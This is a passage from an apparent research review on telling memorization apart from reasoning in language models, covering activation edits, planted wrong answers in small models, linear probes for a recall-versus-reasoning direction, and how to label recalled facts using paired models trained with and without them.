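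These results make a single memorized-or-not label hard to defend for facts. Calling facts "memorized" groups them with passages that the edited model almost never recites, while calling them "not memorized", as Slonski did, groups them with logical reasoning, which the edit hardly affected. Neither label reflects the difference between facts about chief executives and facts about largest cities. Separate labels for recitation and factual recall would avoid the problem.

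The edit also doesn't show whether activations can support such labels. Merullo and colleagues compared how strongly memorized passages and other text activate the flat and curved components. At the input to layer 22's MLP, the flattest half responded 23% more strongly to memorized passages, and the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text. These are averages over many texts, so they don't show how accurately one could classify a single passage.

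### Right answers behind memorized wrong ones

A model that has memorized an answer may still work it out. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reason to Rote* by teaching small models wrong answers. They trained a four-layer model from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers and replaced 5% of the results with random numbers that differed from the correct result in every digit. For example, the training data might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. The model could produce 7143 only by memorizing it.

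For the first few thousand training steps, the model learned to add. By step 4,000 it answered almost all of the altered sums correctly, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000 it began giving the planted answers instead. By the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them, while still adding new numbers almost perfectly.

Du and colleagues then used the logit lens to look for both answers inside the finished model. This method converts the residual stream at an earlier layer into token probabilities as if it came from the final layer. On the altered sums, the top prediction at layer 2 was the first digit of the correct answer about 50% of the time and that of the planted answer about 10% of the time. At layer 3, the final layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. The model evidently still worked out much of the correct answer before producing the memorized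 one.

A second experiment used invented people and relationships. To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", a model has to combine the facts that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. Du and colleagues again planted wrong answers to some questions. On these questions, a linear probe at layer 5 of an eight-layer model identified the correct person more than 30% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

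They also removed the information about the person in the middle, here Drew, from the activations. This made the memorized wrong answers less likely, even though the model could in principle have linked the question directly to the answer. The effect was smaller than for questions the model answered by combining the facts. The circuits for correct and memorized answers also overlapped heavily.

In the addition model, memorization worked through small changes to existing neurons. For example, the model had memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, instead of 7564. The value of the neuron that mattered most for this answer fell from 2.07 early in training to 0.18 at the end, while its response to other sums stayed largely the same. Restoring the early MLP activations greatly weakened the memorized answers but had little effect on new sums.

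Merullo and colleagues found something similar in an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. After their edit, the classifier gave the memorized label for 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. The classifier had kept much of its ability to recognize these images even while giving the wrong labels.

A probe could therefore detect computation in a middle layer and memorization in the last layer while the model produces a single answer, and both results could be right. But these language models are tiny, and a wrong sum is a special case because the model has a rule for calculating the right one, while it can't calculate a fact such as Canberra being the capital of Australia.

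### A direction for recall and reasoning

Several studies have looked for a signal that separates recall from reasoning in larger models. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question and calculated

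r = average activation on reasoning questions − average activation on memory questions

A reasoning question might ask for the value of (5 + 2) × 3, and a memory question for the capital of the USA. In all eight models, reasoning questions mostly had positive values along the direction r and memory questions had negative ones, especially in the middle layers. Hong and colleagues calculated a new direction for each model, so this is evidence that refitting works, but not that a direction from one model would work in another.

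The labels describe the questions, not how a model answers them. Hong and colleagues labeled whole datasets, with school mathematics problems classed as reasoning and PopQA as memory. For MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, they asked GPT-4o to score how much reasoning each question needs. A mathematics problem would still be labeled "reasoning" even if the model had memorized it along with its solution.

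The two kinds of question also use different words. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, measured how much this matters in a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions, matched for length. A single direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 100%, but a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 99.1%. In an earlier version without length matching, question length alone gave 99.4%.

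The near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects a signal for recall. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) raises the same objection to probes for types of logical reasoning.

Hong and colleagues have better evidence from interventions. Adding a multiple of r to the activations raised the base Llama model's accuracy on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro from 24.2% to 33.5%, but Mistral's rose only from 20.8% to 21.7%. They also compared GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in 100 of those problems to make 5,000 variants. Pushing the activations away from reasoning hurt performance more on the variants than on the originals, and a slight push improved it a little on the originals.

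Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized some of the original problems. Differences in topic can't explain this result, because the variants have the same wording apart from details like the numbers. But the new numbers might make some variants harder, and the experiment doesn't identify which originals a model had memorized.

Further training can also change the direction. Nabi compared Qwen3 0.6B with a public version trained further by reinforcement learning. The average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.45, or a turn of 63 degrees, which is much larger than the turn Tsatsos found for harmful requests. A newly fitted probe still had an AUROC of 100%, but Nabi doesn't report how well the old one worked on the new model.

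*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) offers causal evidence that recall and reasoning use different circuits. Disabling the recall circuits sharply reduced factual accuracy without affecting reasoning, and disabling the reasoning circuits did the reverse. Du and colleagues found overlap between the two, but they studied memorized answers to problems that the model could also solve, whereas this paper tested recall and reasoning with separate tasks. It used only 30 questions for each, so a single question changes a score by more than three percentage points.

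### Recalled, inferred or guessed

A probe for factual recall needs examples in which the model recalls a fact, but a model can answer correctly without recalling anything. Suppose a researcher asks a model where 100 people with Swedish-sounding names were born, and 90 of them were born in Sweden. Even if the model has stored none of their birthplaces, it can get 90 right by always answering "Sweden". If the researcher then labels those 90 answers as recalled facts, all of the positive labels are wrong.

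Searching the training corpus is less useful for studying memorized facts than for studying verbatim text. Many documents mention that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so the model may not have learned it from any single one, and removing one would probably not change its answer. A model can also give a correct answer that no document states, for example by combining what it has learned about Adam and Drew.

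Rewording the question shows whether an answer depends on one memorized sentence. It doesn't rule out guessing, because the model can guess Sweden from a Swedish-sounding name however the question is worded. Asking the same question about an invented person with a similar name gives a baseline. If the model is just as confident about the invented person, its correct answer about the real one is weak evidence of recall.

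A model that fails a reworded question may still have memorized the fact. Nabi cites work by Berglund and colleagues showing that models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". A fair test should therefore include several wordings of the question in the same direction as the training text, giving A and asking for B.

Comparing the model with one trained the same way but without the fact removes much of the remaining doubt. The table shows the expected results for an answer that the original model gets right.

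| How the model gets the answer | Reworded question | Model trained without the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting a sentence | Often wrong | Wrong |
| Recalling the fact | Right | Wrong |
| Guessing from a clue such as the name | Right | Right |
| Inferring it from other facts | Right | Right, if it has the other facts |

Researchers can make this comparison practical by inventing the facts, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues did for *FictionalQA*, because they then know which documents contain those facts. The *Hubble* pairs of models, with their added biographies, would also suit this test.

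Suppose a model trained on invented biographies answers 80 of 100 questions about them correctly, and its partner, trained without them, answers 30 correctly. If all 30 are among the 80, then 50 answers needed the biographies. Labelling all 80 as recalled would include 30 (38% of the positives) that the model could have given without the biographies. The other 50 are a much better training set, once the researcher has removed any that the model gives only when prompted with the original wording and any that it inferred from other biographies.

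A researcher could then use the same pair of models to test a probe, by putting the 50 facts into newly written sentences and running both models on them. A probe that only recognizes biographies would score the sentences about equally in both models, while a probe for factual recall should score them higher in the model that has the facts. As with verbatim text, the test would also need sentences that the model predicts confidently for reasons other than recall, for example because it can copy the answer from the prompt.
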